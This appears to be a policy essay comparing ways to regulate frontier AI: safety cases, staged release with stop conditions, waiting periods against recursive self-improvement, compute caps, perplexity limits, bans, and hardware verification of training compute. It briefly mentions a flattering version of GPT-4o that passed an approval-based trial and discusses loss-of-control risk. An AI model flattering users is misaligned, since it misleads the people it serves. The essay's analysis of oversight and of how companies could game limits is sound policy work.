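| Rule | What somebody must predict | Who predicts it | What enforcement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the company | Whether it will be safe with models it hasn't built yet | Regulator | A forecast |
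| Duty to show safety | How the model will behave in use | Developer, then regulator | A forecast |
| Power to block training or release | Whether this model is too dangerous | Officials | A forecast |
| Staged release | Which harms will show up early and can be reversed | Whoever writes the stop conditions | A count, if monitors recognise the harm |
| Waiting period | How much time is enough | Lawmakers | Mostly a clock |
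| Cap on computing | How much computing is dangerous | Lawmakers | A count |
| Ban | Whether anyone could build such a system safely | Lawmakers | A count or a forecast, depending on the wording |

Lawmakers still have to pick the number of days or chips, and they may pick badly, but they don't have to understand each new model to set the number.

### What happens when nobody can tell

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In November he proposed extending this power to training and internal use.

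Amodei knows that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He therefore used to support only disclosure laws, but he now thinks the dangers are clear enough to test for. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

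When the evidence is unclear, a release goes ahead if officials have to show that the model is dangerous, but waits if the developer has to show that it is safe. Requiring developers to show safety therefore protects the public better against honest mistakes, at least in theory.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that such a duty would fail in practice. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A strict regulator would have to refuse every such model, which amounts to a ban. Westover expects commercial pressure to produce a lenient regulator instead, so that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The rule would also give developers a reason to avoid difficult tests, since a bad result could stop the project. And it would do nothing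 about the theft of a model the company had decided not to release.

Lifland, Westover's colleague at the AI Futures Project, still wants the government to have the power to block models. Lifland expects many contested judgement calls, but thinks such a power is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. That seems right, though a regulator could miss what the companies have missed.

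Licensing the company has a similar weakness. Officials could examine the company's security, staff and record, and revoke its licence after a serious failure. This would keep out reckless developers, but a competent company with a clean record can still misjudge its next model.

Congress has not yet passed any of this. In July the White House sent developers a draft framework for testing frontier models, which it called voluntary. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz considered it mandatory in practice.

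### Drugs and aircraft

In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was inadequate. She did not predict that the drug would cause birth defects, but because the company had to show that it was safe, her doubts were enough to delay approval until late 1961, when doctors abroad discovered the danger. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

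This is the best precedent for a duty to show safety, because it worked even though no one at the FDA foresaw the harm. But it also depended on patients in other countries taking the drug first. If every country held back a new AI model, the delay would help only if researchers used the time to learn about the model.

Drug approval is also slow and expensive. Amodei says a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European process. A language model that waited that long would be far out of date. A Tufts University estimate puts the cost of developing one new drug at $2.6 billion, including the drugs that fail and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Some patients die while they wait, which is why AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988. Amodei wants drug regulators to move faster, but he also wants stricter rules on AI.

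He prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for AI regulation. The FAA isn't quick either, typically taking 5 to 9 years to certify a new type of aircraft, but it has much better science to work with. Aviation rules require a failure that would destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 3 billion trouble-free hours to prove that by testing alone. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and the number of independent backups, which nobody can do for a language model.

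The FAA still makes mistakes, especially when it relies on the manufacturer. It had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, whose engineers assumed that pilots would react within seconds if new flight-control software misfired. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing employees had also misled the FAA about the software, so the failure involved deception as well as error. After the second crash, regulators around the world could ground the aircraft without having to forecast anything, and American airlines could not fly it for 20 months. A similar power to suspend the use of an AI model would be useful whenever the model runs on its developer's own servers.

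### Releasing a model in stages

A regulator could require developers to release each model to a small share of users first, as OpenAI already does by choice. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and 500 million people hold one conversation each in the first week. A full release leads to about 5,000 bad cases that week. If the regulator limits the first release to 1% of those people, there are about 50.

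The law could also set a stop condition, such as three confirmed serious cases. If the developer's monitors recognise one bad case in ten, they can expect to find five of the 50 and have about an 88% chance of finding at least three. If they recognise only one in a hundred, that chance falls to about 1.4%, and the developer will almost certainly release the model to everyone.

A stop condition can work even if nobody knows the failure rate beforehand, so it is a much better rule for dealing with honest error than a safety case. But someone has to choose what the monitors look for. OpenAI's small trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o measured users' approval, and a stop condition based on approval would not have ended the trial.

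Staging also does little to prevent a rare catastrophe. Suppose one conversation in a billion leads to a disaster. A first stage of 5 million conversations would have a 99.5% chance of passing without a disaster, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from a clean result. The full release would then have a 39% chance of causing at least one disaster in its first week.

Several other harms would escape the rule:

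- An attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face, happens before the first stage begins.
- A model that people can download has no second stage, because the developer can't take back the copies.
- Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to do visible damage.
- Someone planning a biological weapon needs only one account, and may be among the first 1%.

A regulator could treat use by the company's own staff and agents as the first stage of release, with the same monitoring and stop conditions as later stages. It would need a different rule for downloadable models and for irreversible harms.

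### Limits on pace

Many people in the industry now talk about "pacing" AI rather than pausing it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains that pacing means choosing the speed of progress and slowing down when security or institutions can't keep up. He complains that nobody has settled how this would work. There are at least three serious proposals, based on time, computing power and a measure of the model itself.

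Amodei's version is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days.

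This rule depends mostly on elapsed time, though somebody must still decide which models are "significantly" better and which research counts. It applies whether or not the developer believes its model is safe. Lifland projects that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are highly uncertain. Westover suggests a six-month wait, or a rule that bars developers from doing AI research with any model made after January 2026.

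Another option is to limit the share of computing that companies use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%, with companies disclosing how they use their chips and an independent auditor checking the figures. In their example, a company that now uses 64% of its computing this way would move most of that share to serving customers and to safety research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

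OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because they see human control as both the reason to build AI and the reason to restrain it. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too dismissive, because OpenAI has suggested a way to measure the thresholds, but it has not said where they should be. Judging whether safeguards are "sufficient" also has the same problem as a safety case.

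The suggested measure is perplexity, which is e^L for a model with loss L. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

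Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might comply with the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be harder to game than a safety case, and would support it alongside other measures.

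### Whether the computing thresholds are in the right place

Lawmakers have mostly relied on a simpler measure, the total number of operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

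On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified, and that many of the models used "considerably less".

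Most of Anthropic's models from 2026 therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The law still covers the company if it has trained, or begun to train, a larger model, but it doesn't require a transparency report for the smaller ones. More of them probably meet Europe's threshold, but Anthropic hasn't published exact figures, so outsiders can't tell how many.

McCandlish drew the same conclusion, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said relying only on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, although the limited damage would probably have exempted it from California's reporting duty anyway. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its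 rivals because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

The basic problem with a fixed computing threshold is that methods become more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who for this reason prefers perplexity to computing as a measure.

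The threshold also errs in the other direction. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and many of those will be well behind the frontier. Even developers find it hard to predict how many models will cross a compute threshold. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, said Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below 10^26 FLOP but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those models may well have been bigger, but most have stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

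It isn't always clear what to count as part of a model's training. A developer might train a small model on text written by a large one, then report only the small model's training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes, and propose seven principles for closing them. Lawmakers could avoid some of the trouble by regulating every advanced model from any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. Spending would also have to be counted, but improvements in efficiency would not take the company below the threshold.

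### Bans

MIRI wants an international halt, led by the United States and China, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Its draft agreement would forbid training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. It would require countries to put any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (Nvidia AI chips introduced in 2022), or the equivalent, in a monitored site. It would also ban research that makes training more efficient, though inspectors would find compliance with that ban much harder to check.

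A halt depends on only one big prediction, that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely. It does not rely on any developer's motives or knowledge. If the prediction is wrong, people needlessly lose years of medical and scientific progress.

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause first, to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Chinese companies could still catch up, and the American lead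 is far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks alignment needs.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Somebody would have to judge whether a system had those traits. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would cover models people already use. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Donald Trump could veto either bill.

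Some nonprofits are seeking a similar result in court. On 12 November, Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A judge without technical staff would have to weigh a disaster that hasn't happened and that experts disagree about. If the suit succeeded, executives might also become less willing to voice their fears publicly.

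### Regulatory capture and small models

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is partly about fixed costs. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.04% for one with $50 billion. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying Amodei's plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

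Established companies in many industries have used regulation to keep out competitors, so it is reasonable to worry that AI companies might do the same. But according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a business that adapts a small model would not have to pay to comply.

Some details also count against the idea that Anthropic is trying to protect itself. It recommends a computing threshold that it expects to hurt Anthropic more than most rivals. A company that wanted comfortable rules would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. These details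 don't prove that the rules would stay fair after lobbying. Safety cases would be especially open to favouritism because regulators would have no clear standard to apply.

Exempting small companies answers Sacks's objection but could leave smaller models unchecked. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, particularly ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A developer may release such a model in good faith but be unable to predict what a stranger will turn it into. Officials could require tests in which experts deliberately remove the safeguards and see what the model can then do. The tests would have to take place before release, and officials would have no authority over a model published abroad.

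A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, whatever its size, though that would again require a forecast. Regulating only the largest developers is easier to enforce and fairer to small firms, but it would mainly help until the same abilities appear in models that anyone can download.

### Checking without the developer's word

A count of training operations is only useful if the company can't make it up. Training leaves physical traces because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The table assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

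| Training run | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (California's threshold) | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations (MIRI's limit) | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The same work would take fewer chips if they were newer. The largest run needs a site that would be hard to hide from satellite imagery and electricity companies, while the chips for the smallest would fit in an ordinary building. This helps explain MIRI's limit of 16 chips, since 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

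Counting chips is the easiest check to start. A few companies design almost all advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Governments could require a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner, but no complete register exists. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips are enough for a training run well above the EU's threshold.

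Inspectors could check compliance by visiting data centres, counting the machines and reading the electricity meters. International inspectors have done comparable work at nuclear sites for decades, but no treaty gives anyone the right to do it for AI. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a count what the machines were being used for, because the same chips can train a model or run one that answers customers' questions.

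Inspectors need records to check compliance. Under the plan for rationing computing, a company would log the chip-hours of every task, and an auditor would compare the total with the number of chips the company has. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not stop a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A company with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If it hid 6% of them in a secret training run, it could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

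Hardware-based verification would have the chips produce evidence of compliance. The simplest kind checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Nvidia built location software in 2025 but let customers decide whether to install it.

Checking what a chip has computed is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's parameters during training. The developer would later give inspectors its record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same snapshots. Chips already have some of the security features this needs, but the full system is still being researched. Nobody has shown that it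 could withstand years of tampering by a government that owned the chips.

All these checks assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power. backslashN fears that Kaplan's figures are bad news for international agreements, because a secret project might need far fewer chips than the agreements' designers assumed. A reader, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed out in reply that Kaplan had described most of Anthropic's models, not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guesses that training a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the improved methods of 2026. A secret project would then need tens of thousands of H100s for several months, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the project would need about a tenth as many chips after two years.
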